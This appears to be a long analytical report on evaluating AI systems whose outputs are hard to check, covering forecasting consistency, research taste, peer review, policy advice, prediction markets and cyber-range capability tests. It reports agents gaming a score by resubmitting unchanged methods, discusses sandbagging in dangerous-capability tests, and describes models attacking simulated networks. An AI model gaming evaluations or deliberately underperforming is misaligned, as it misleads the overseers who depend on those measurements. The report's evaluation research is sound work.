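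Fluri and colleagues tested forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old models. They asked, for instance, whether women would hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035, and separately whether women would hold half or fewer. The two probabilities must add up to 100%. GPT-4's sum was off by more than 20 percentage points on 11% of such pairs, and GPT-3.5's on 53%. Rewording a question shifted GPT-4's answer by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases.

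GPT-4 seemed to do much worse on Bayes' rule, with serious violations in 59% of cases. This rule requires that for any two events A and B,

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A).

Part of the gap comes from how the study measured violations. It took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of only 0.04 reached the threshold of 0.2. If a model gives A a 50% chance, B a 40% chance, and each a 60% chance given the other, the two sides are 0.30 and 0.24. That counts as a serious violation, although few people would notice anything wrong with the four numbers. The 59% is therefore not comparable with the other rates.

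The researchers also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Failures on opposite questions fell from 11% to 3%, but the model did slightly worse on reworded questions and no better on Bayes' rule. If this is typical, a developer could train a model to pass known checks without making it more consistent in general, so evaluators would need to keep some checks secret.

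The bail test assumed that a worse criminal record should not make a judge more lenient. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 real suspects, and versions of those records with the number or seriousness of the crimes changed. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail for the original record and granted it for a worse one. Lawyers can agree that this is absurd even when they disagree about whether the suspect should get bail.

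None of these checks can prove that a system is better than people. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question satisfies all the rules about probabilities above, and a judge who refuses bail to everyone never favours the worse record, so both are consistent but useless. Leela's outputs contradict each other in ways that a beginner can see, yet it still beats every grandmaster. Counting contradictions therefore can't establish which of two systems is stronger, and the evidence that Leela is superhuman comes from the games it wins.

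## Research taste, judged by peers, by later success and by proxies

Research taste is skill at choosing which questions, experiments and explanations are worth pursuing. There is nothing like Leela's games for checking it. When a biologist picks one of three projects, her colleagues can tell her straight away what they think of her choice. It may take ten years to see whether the project succeeds, and that will also depend on luck and on how well her team works. She will never learn what the other two projects would have found.

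*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Interpretation is easier to check than the choice of problem, because another experiment can expose a misread result, but no experiment will show that a researcher who solved a dull problem perfectly should have worked on something else.

### Two committees for the same papers

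NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how well its reviewers agree. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the experiment they ran as conference chairs in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees. The table shows the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process.

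| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. If they had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on roughly 64. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, though that share is uncertain because so few papers were accepted. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept between 38% and a little over 60% of the papers the first accepted.

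The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 203 of them, or 23%, and that about half of the accepted papers would again change if the process were rerun. Although the conference had grown a great deal since 2014, its decisions don't seem to have become more arbitrary.

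More careful reviewing would probably remove only some of the disagreement. After adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in scores to opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. Even co-authors disagree about the quality of papers they wrote together. NeurIPS's *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions* suggests that the question may have "no objectively right answer". Perfect agreement among reviewers wouldn't prove that their decisions were right, just as a model's consistent answers can still be wrong.

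This noise matters when a developer announces that a conference has accepted a paper by its AI system. In 2014, Committee 2 accepted 22 of the 123 papers that Committee 1 had rejected, or 18%. A developer with ten papers of that standard would have about an 86% chance of getting at least one accepted. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, object that developers can generate many papers cheaply and report only the acceptances. Sakana did disclose that it had submitted three papers to a workshop in 2025, one of which scored well enough for acceptance.

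### Waiting for citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often other researchers had cited the submitted papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Selection probably explains part of the difference, because the accepted papers had all scored well and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation. But the reviewers did reject some very influential work, including one paper that has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

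These results count against the reviewers only if citations measure quality better than the reviewers do, which is doubtful. Researchers also cite papers because the authors are famous, the topic is fashionable or the paper comes with a useful data set. Citations don't show whether a company has adopted a method. They can also come very late. Gregor Mendel published his work on heredity in peas in 1866, and it had almost no influence until 1900.

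Seven years is too long to wait when evaluating an AI system, so some researchers use faster proxies. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes earlier work that used citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model on citation data to judge which papers would have more impact. The model still did well when the papers it compared were similar in topic, date, authors and institutions, so it hadn't just learned to favour famous laboratories. But because it was trained on citations, it couldn't learn to recognise good work that the field ignores.

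*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the ideas that six recent models propose with the research that people in the same area later did. The models were reasonably good at finding the directions a field was working on, but much worse at finding the concrete approaches. Even when they generated up to 17 times as many ideas, they remained well below the human level. Like the grandmasters' grades, this method measures resemblance to people, so an approach better than any the field had thought of would not raise a model's score.

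### Carrying the ideas out

Another way to test an idea is to try it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested ideas for new ways to prompt language models, some written by human experts and some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, who spent an average of about 100 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored them from 1 to 10, both as proposals and as finished projects.

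| | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness once carried out | Overall score of the proposal | Overall score of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 24 AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher as proposals, but their overall scores fell by 2.0 points once the projects were finished, significantly more than the 0.6-point drop for the human ideas (p = 0.004). The finished human projects scored higher than the AI projects, but with so few projects, that difference was not statistically significant.

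Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work, while reviewers of the projects could see whether it did. The AI also proposed some impractical studies. In six projects, the researchers replaced its plan to recruit human raters with automatic grading, which saved time and money but weakened the evidence. Leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now very old, so the scores are little evidence about the taste of current models. The study is more useful as a test of peer opinion. For most of the qualities that reviewers scored, a proposal's score only weakly predicted the resulting project's score. To learn whether a system has good ideas, an evaluator therefore needs to have some of them carried out, although reviewers still have to judge the results.

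Experiments can check one part of research taste, the ability to predict which of two ideas for reaching the same goal will work better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs to predict which idea had won on more of the paper's benchmarks, and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The resulting system was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

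On 45 harder pairs about language processing, the system was right on 29 and the majority vote of five specialists was right on 22. This is promising, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about 14% of the time if both were equally good and their errors were independent. The specialists also spent only about nine minutes on each pair. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach with results from public leaderboards. Such predictions could help a laboratory decide which experiment to run first, but only after somebody has chosen the goal and the benchmarks.

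Jaffe and Sherburn test a longer part of the research process. In their benchmark, a model designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them. They measure taste by how much computing the model needs to reach a certain score. If an expert needs 100 hours of computing and the model needs 50, the model counts as having twice the expert's taste. The scale extends above the human range, and no judge has to recognise a clever experiment.

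According to Jaffe and Sherburn, this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025 for the leading models. At that rate it would grow about tenfold in ten months. But the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, which corresponds to between fourfold and almost sixtyfold growth over those ten months. The benchmark has only eight tasks, and it doesn't test whether a model can pick an interesting problem.

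### The same model with and without a target

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could answer open-ended research questions. They took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

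The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reasons for the rejections are more informative than the rejections themselves, because NeurIPS rejects most human papers too.

Both agents started with hypotheses much like the authors' own, then abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and found many of the same problems the authors did, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

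The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have undervalued an approach unlike their own. Any such bias probably didn't decide the outcome, because a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence is a fault in any approach. GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes when it attempted one of the questions. However, two questions are a very small sample, and no human researcher tried to answer them in six days for comparison. The team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of its core members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

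Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, got much better results from the same model on a different kind of task. Their agents tried to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, made-up facts and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Between three and five benchmarks measured each fault. The agents could propose a training method, see its scores and try again for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

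share of the gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the model's score before training and 1 is a perfect score. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They therefore couldn't get a good result by improving one benchmark and neglecting the others. An automatic check also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

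The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen. But they did not eliminate the faults. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. The researchers also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

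The agents also took an average of 6.4 hours to beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, and did so on all seven faults for which people had proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150, and luck probably raised its score.

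A second experiment is more relevant to taste. The researchers gave agents a human idea as a starting point in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so human advice about methods seems to have added little on a problem this well defined.

The numerical target made it possible to check this work without judging the agents' reasoning, but people had to supply that target by choosing the ten faults and selecting and testing the benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks mattered because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. Agents also can't work in this way on a fault that nobody has noticed or learned to measure, and no score can show whether a benchmark measures what makes deception dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in these kinds of judgment to go undetected.

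### Does skill on checkable tasks bring judgment with it?

Wei's law predicts fast progress on tasks with a good checker. Research taste might improve too, since finding a proof requires deciding which approaches to abandon. But a model that practises only on problems somebody has set may never learn to recognise a question that isn't worth answering.

Kirgis and colleagues found some indirect evidence that training on checkable tasks also improves judgment. Developers rely largely on verifiable rewards to train models to reason before they answer. In trial runs with this reasoning turned off, Opus 4.8 agents skimmed the literature and produced papers that were much harder to understand. Reasoning made the papers better, but the main failures remained. The rapid gains that Jaffe and Sherburn measured also fit this explanation, although newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides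 this training.

Wen and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. OpenAI's o1 and o3, early models trained to reason, predicted which idea would win about as well as GPT-4.1, which had no such training. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before it was trained on past results. The researchers asked about each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted conflicting answers as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%. The study's description of such scores as no better than guessing is therefore too harsh. If GPT-4.1 contradicted itself on a fifth of the pairs, for example, it was right on about 65% of the others.

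Even so, training GPT-4.1 on the results of past experiments raised its score to 77%, while reasoning ability made little difference. This suggests that models can learn this part of taste from outcomes but need practice on the task itself. *IdeaTaste* also found that models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than later models did, although the later models are generally better at mathematics and code. The later models may have worse taste, or they may propose good ideas that people haven't pursued, and measuring resemblance to human ideas can't distinguish between these explanations.

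None of these comparisons isolates the effect of verifiable rewards. For a cleaner test, researchers could take two copies of one model, train only one on checkable tasks, and ask both to propose research projects. They could then have people carry out the proposals, as Si and colleagues did.

Any such test should also measure partial progress, as the test of twelve models mentioned earlier did. Each model had to reproduce an experiment from the original work on AI debate. In the experiment, two players take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and a small neural network decides between them after seeing only six pixels. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three attempts.

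Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, and all three attempts by GPT-5.6 succeeded. But the number of requirements that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Some of the later failed attempts came very close to succeeding. In one kind of error, a missing minus sign made the two opponents cooperate.

The pass rate can rise much faster than the underlying skill, as with a rubric that requires every criterion. A model that meets each requirement independently 80% of the time meets all 14 on 4% of attempts. If it meets each one 90% of the time, it meets all 14 on 23% of attempts, and at 99% this rises to 87%.

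The two papers the NeurIPS authors rejected may still reflect similar progress, since the authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting. But the debate test covers only one task, and the researcher could list the task's requirements because somebody had already done the experiment. For an unanswered question, reviewers could score parts of the work, such as whether the data suit the question, but couldn't know in advance everything a good answer would need.

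## Strategy and policy advice, where the alternative is never observed

Like the biologist who picked one of three projects, a minister who follows an adviser's plan sees only what happened, not what would have happened otherwise, so she can't tell how much the advice was worth. Large decisions are also rare, and luck strongly affects how they turn out.

### Half of every comparison is missing

Statisticians call the results that would follow from each possible choice potential outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment on one unit, such as a patient, a company or a country, as

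effect = Y(t) − Y(c),

where Y(t) is the outcome if the unit gets the treatment and Y(c) is the outcome if it gets the alternative. Nobody can observe both for the same unit, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. An example in van Buuren's *Problem of causal inference* is a patient called Joyce, who gets the standard treatment and lives for another four years. With a new kind of surgery she would have died after one. The standard treatment gained her three years, but her doctors will never know that, because at least half of the information they need is missing.

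To show that an AI adviser is better than a human one, an evaluator needs to know how each adviser's recommendation would turn out. If both recommend the same thing, neither did better, whatever the result. If they disagree, the client can follow only one of them, so the evaluator never sees how the other's advice would have turned out.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that nothing would have changed without the action. People who flick a switch and see the light come on are sure they caused it, because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. The assumption is much less safe for a retailer whose sales rise after it adopts a new strategy, since sales might have risen anyway. The other is to run a randomized experiment, which estimates the average effect but not the effect in any single case. An average of zero could mean that the advice did nothing,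 or that it helped half the companies as much as it harmed the rest.

### How slowly skill shows through noise

Fund managers are relatively easy to assess, because a market index shows roughly what their clients would have earned without them. A manager's information ratio is the average amount by which she beats the index each year, divided by the standard deviation of that amount. If she beats it by 2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 4, her ratio is 0.5. Firstlinks' *Making sense of performance statistics* considers a ratio of 0.5 over more than ten years worthy of respect, and gives the formula

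t-statistic = information ratio × √(number of years).

By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 counts as evidence of skill. This manager's expected t-statistic reaches 2 after 16 years, since 0.5 × √16 = 2, but she has only about an even chance of passing the threshold by then. For an 80% chance, she needs about 31 years. Among 1,000 managers with no skill at all, about 23 will have a t-statistic above 2 after 16 years, so an investor who looks for the best records will find many that are due to luck.

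Advisers on strategy or policy make far fewer decisions. If an adviser chooses correctly between two options 60% of the time, an evaluator needs about 96 decisions to distinguish that record from the 50% expected of a coin flip, because, as with games of chess, a 95% confidence interval after n decisions extends about 0.98/√n on either side. At two large decisions a year, that would take 48 years, again with only an even chance of success. To show that an AI adviser that is right 70% of the time beats a human who is right 60% of the time, an evaluator would need about 173 decisions from each.

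These figures are optimistic because they depend on someone being able to tell afterwards which decisions were right. But an AI system, unlike a human adviser, can advise thousands of clients at once, so an evaluator can look for a small average effect across many companies instead of waiting decades for evidence from one.

### The same adviser for hundreds of firms

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. They gave about half of the owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. They ran the trial for five months and compared the two groups' revenues and profits, so no judge had to decide whether the advice was good.

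The trial found no significant average effect. Without adjusting for the firms' initial performance, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.22 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. According to the published version of the study, owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the AI, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. These subgroup estimates are less certain than the overall average because each subgroup contains fewer firms.

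The two kinds of owner asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers attribute the gains and losses mainly to the owners' judgment. The trial therefore measured the adviser and the client together. That is the right measure for deciding whether to offer business owners a chatbot, but a poor measure of the adviser alone, because an owner who can't recognise the best suggestion may ignore it. If clients reject a superhuman adviser's best ideas, as the doctors in Manheim's example would, a trial like this one will show no benefit. Researchers could avoid the problem by picking one of the AI's suggestions at random and paying the owner to carry it out, but they would have to accept paying for some bad ideas.

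*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a larger trial, a month-long experiment covering over 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China, with access to a chatbot assigned to patients at random. Patients' and doctors' decisions shifted in whatever direction the chatbot advised. This shows that the advice influenced decisions, but bad advice could produce the same shift. To find out whether the decisions were better, researchers would have to follow the patients' health.

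In trials with small firms, advice given to one participant can also affect the others, which is mostly not a problem in trials with patients. If an AI advises one kiosk on a street to cut its prices, that kiosk may win customers from its neighbours, but if every kiosk gets the same advice, each may keep the customers it had and make less profit. A trial that gives the advice to half the kiosks measures the first effect and would be a bad guide to the second. For decisions such as a central bank's interest rate, a trial is impossible, because the country has only one interest rate at a time.

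### Predicting what policy experiments will find

Researchers run many randomized trials of policies, and evaluators can ask an AI system to predict the results before they are published. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, did this with studies whose results first became public in 2026. Vivalt gave the models the plan researchers had filed before each study and had them estimate the effects without web access. To reduce the risk that a model had seen the results in training, Vivalt tested each model only on papers released after its training data ended.

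For GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, this left 862 questions from 21 papers. The table compares its errors with those of two simple methods. Errors are given in standard deviations of the outcome each study measured, so if exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, an error of 0.05 is half a point.

| Forecast | Median error | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
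| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Always zero | not given | not given | 0.040 |

The errors look tiny, partly because most policies have small effects. Always predicting zero gives a mean squared error of 0.040, which implies a typical effect of about √0.040 = 0.2 standard deviations. Astra's typical error, calculated the same way, is about 0.15. Some of that error is noise in the trials, and where Vivalt could subtract the noise, the error falls to about 0.12.

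This is useful to a government that has no trial to consult, but it may not be enough to choose between good options. If one tutoring scheme raises marks by 0.15 standard deviations and another by 0.10, errors of this size could easily reverse their ranking. The models' uncertainty estimates do seem roughly accurate, since about 80% of the results fell within the ranges they had given an 80% chance.

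This method is a strong check on advice because almost all of the studies were randomized, so the models had to predict what a policy causes. It can also measure accuracy beyond human ability. But Vivalt compared the models with simple formulas rather than with experts answering the same questions, so the results can't show whether the models are superhuman. Newer models were only slightly more accurate than most of the older ones, and the differences were not always statistically significant.

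The questions also cover only part of an adviser's job. Vivalt's method extracted 14,103 questions from the plans but could use only 1,459, mostly because the papers reported no result that clearly matched the other questions. Researchers also tend to run trials of policies they can try on some people and not others, which excludes most decisions about war, trade and interest rates. The sample includes only policies that someone had already thought of, whereas a brilliant adviser might propose a new one.

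### Why a forecast conditional on a policy can mislead

When no trial is possible, an evaluator might compare forecasts of what will happen if the government adopts a policy and what will happen if it doesn't. People can bet on such questions in conditional prediction markets, which refund the bets on whichever condition doesn't come true. But even if both forecasts are perfectly accurate, the difference between them may be a poor measure of the policy's effect.

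For example, imagine that a stimulus package always lowers the chance of high unemployment by 10 percentage points. In a bad year, the chance falls from 70% to 60%, and in a good year from 20% to 10%. Both kinds of year are equally likely. Officials can see which kind is coming, but traders can't. The officials adopt the package in 80% of bad years and 20% of good ones. The chances of high unemployment are then

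- with the package: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%
- without it: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%.

The package helps every time, but the market's correct prices make it look harmful because the traders have estimated what accompanies the policy, not what it causes. An AI forecaster would get the best expected score by giving the same misleading answers, because a scoring rule compares each forecast only with outcomes in the years when its condition is met.

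Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* gives a real example of this ambiguity. In 2022, a play-money market implied an 18% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and a 5.4% chance if it didn't. Traders may have thought the no-fly zone itself was dangerous. They may also have thought that only aggressive leaders would declare one, and that such leaders would do other dangerous things too.

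The usual remedy is to let chance make some of the decisions. Dynomight suggests that the government roll a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, the market refunds everyone and the government does what it likes. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides whether to adopt the policy. Since traders can make money only when the coin decides, they have to forecast what the policy would cause. In the example, they would put the chance of high unemployment at 35% with the package and 45% without it, matching the true difference of 10 points.

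The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using such markets to choose policies, thinks randomizing is rarely necessary. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he argues that the bias arises only when whoever makes the decision uses information learned after the market set its prices. A government could avoid this by letting informed officials trade and by deciding at an announced time, directly after the market closes. This works in principle, since the officials in the example would reveal which kind of year was coming when they traded. But many officials would be unwilling or legally unable to bet on what they know, so relying on this for important policies seems risky.

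Letting the market's prices make the decision doesn't remove the bias either. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* describes a market on two coins, in which the coin with the higher price is tossed and bets on the other are refunded. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader may pay more for B, because if other traders discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall, it won't be tossed, and she will get her money back. When someone ran this experiment and promised to reveal the truth about coin B a day before the market closed, traders priced B well above A until then. Hanson accepts that those prices were biased and recommends adding waiting to the list of choices.

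Making decisions at random does little harm when there are many small ones. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project in which people bet on whether published studies will hold up when repeated. Each study might have a 5% chance of being picked for a repeat, and bets on the picked studies would pay 20 times as much, so people would have equal reason to think carefully about all of them. A government that makes two large decisions a year, however, would roll a 20 only about once a decade. The die would still give traders a reason to answer the right question, but collecting 96 random decisions to check how well they do would take about 960 years. *Decision Selection Bias*, a post by Hanson on Overcoming Bias, suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes the government would otherwise adopt. This is safer than randomly adopting bad ideas, but it corrects only the forecasts of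 what happens without the change.

Astral Codex Ten suggests asking an AI forecaster what effect a policy would have, even though nobody could grade the answer. The forecasting startup FutureSearch has added this feature. A good record on questions like Vivalt's would be some reason to trust the answers, since those questions are also about effects, but the trials behind them mostly cover much smaller policies.

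### Simulated businesses and wars

In a simulation such as the strategy game Freeciv, researchers can observe the outcomes of both a strategy and its alternative, and the program calculates the score exactly. But the score depends on rules that somebody invented.

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business with $500 to start. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it ended with about $840. A few months later, Anthropic let a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run a small real shop in its office. The model lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts. The simulated customers had bought according to a formula and couldn't haggle. The case shows how a simulation can leave out something that success depends on, though one shop and one human player are very little evidence about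 either setting, and both models are now old.

War games are harder to check against reality because two large nuclear powers have never fought a war from which designers could learn the right rules. Some war games don't produce a score at all. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) presented a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but could be more aggressive. The comparison shows how the models differ from the experts, but not which of them would have handled the crisis better.

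Evaluators can make simulations more informative by varying the rules. A strategy that succeeds under fifty plausible versions of how customers or enemies behave is more likely to work in reality than one that succeeds only under the designer's favourite, though all fifty may omit the same important fact.

### What experts' ratings of advice are worth

Many evaluators have no outcome, trial or credible simulation to check advice against, so they ask experts to rate the advice itself. A panel of former officials can read two unlabelled memos on youth unemployment and notice that one proposes something illegal, gets the budget wrong or leaves out the need for employers to cooperate. The panel can find these faults without predicting what either plan would do, but finding them doesn't show whether the plan in the better memo would create more jobs.

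Ratings of business plans have the same limitation. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) reports that 36 students who practised with an AI tool called Vantage wrote plans that scored 67.6% on average, compared with 60.5% for 16 students who didn't. The students were randomly assigned, so the comparison is fair, although the p-value of 0.047 implies that the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to about 14 points. But the scores are a proxy for success in business. In a Kenyan trial that measured profits, access to an AI adviser had no clear average benefit. The two trials don't contradict each other, because they tested different kinds of help on different people, but they show why a better plan doesn't prove that the business will do better.

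Political experts rarely get the quick, clear feedback that helps people learn skilled judgment. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 of their probability forecasts and scored the forecasts against what happened. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that, on average, the experts were roughly as accurate as someone who gave every possible outcome the same chance, and less accurate than simple rules that extrapolated past trends. About 15% of the events they had called impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they had called certain didn't.

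Experts who were more confident or more often quoted in the media tended to be less accurate. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. When a forecast failed, experts often said that it had almost come true or soon would. The first excuse is a claim about an outcome nobody observed, so experts could keep their reputations, at least in their own eyes, as long as no one tracked their accuracy.

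Poor forecasters can still give good advice. A doctor who can't predict how long a patient will live may know from trials which drug will help. But most political experts have no such trials, so Tetlock's results are a good reason to doubt that a panel of them could tell a superhuman policy memo from one that is merely confident and well written. An evaluator could improve the evaluation by choosing raters with good forecasting records, or by asking each memo's author for predictions that can be checked within a year.

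### Disagreements about values

Two economists agree that a higher minimum wage would give 300,000 workers an extra £20 a week and put 5,000 people out of work, but only one recommends it. Even if someone could observe what happened both with and without the increase, and the estimates were exactly right, neither economist would have any reason to change her mind.

The workers gain £6 million a week in total, or £1,200 for each lost job. The first economist thinks losing a job is less bad than 60 other workers losing a total of £1,200 a week, and the second thinks it is worse. An evaluator can score the forecasts of pay and jobs as well as the available evidence allows, and leave the choice between higher pay and more jobs to whoever has the authority to make it. Astral Codex Ten proposes that AI advisers work this way with voters, describing what the country might look like under each candidate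 and letting voters decide which they prefer.

Hanson's proposal would similarly have people choose a measure of national welfare and use markets to estimate which policies raise it. Gelman (2005), in *Questions about Futarchy*, thinks that formal decision rules suit institutions whose members agree on goals and need to justify their decisions carefully. A hospital trying to reduce infections is one example. In politics, people who expect to lose from a policy will also fight over the measure, because a government that maximises GDP will make different choices from one that maximises the income of its poorest citizens.

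Expert ratings often mix disagreement about what a policy will do with disagreement about which effects matter more. If a panel gives the memo in favour of a higher minimum wage 8 out of 10 and the memo against it 5, the panel may have found better evidence in the first, or its members may care more about low pay than about lost jobs. Asking them to rate each memo's forecasts separately from its recommendation would help to show which, as long as their preferences don't influence what they think will happen.

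## Which dangerous capabilities can be checked by outcome

Before releasing an AI system, its developer may want to know whether the system could take over a company's network, help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. Evaluators can test the first by building a network and letting the system attack it. They can't safely let it try the other two, so they test parts of each task or ask experts.

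Even a good test gives much firmer evidence when the system succeeds than when it fails. Taking over a test network shows that a model can take over that network. A model that fails may lack the ability, but the evaluators may also have given it poor instructions or too little time, or the test may have stopped it for an irrelevant reason. The model may also have held back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

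A model's failure on a test can be misleading. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the Anthropic model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a site with industrial control systems. AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network. A few weeks later, a newer version of the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

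Failures are even less informative when a test includes few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack 2% of the time. It has an 82% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test, but a criminal who uses it for 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. Ten failures out of ten rule out only success rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence.

Successes can also mislead, for instance if the model found the answer online. But evaluators can read the record of a success to see how the model did it, while a failure's record shows only what the model tried.

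### Cyber-attacks

Attacks on computer networks are easy to check by outcome because an attacker either gets the administrator's password or doesn't. AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test models on such attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

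AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. On its own, this is weak evidence of improvement, since two equally good versions would differ by at least as much as these two did about 37% of the time. But one success would have been enough to show that the model could take over a network like the one in The Last Ones.

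The Last Ones had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access. AISI then built harder ranges. In December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the results on the hardest one, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

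According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that weren't interrupted by an infrastructure fault. The 12 successes imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under these conditions is above roughly 74%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

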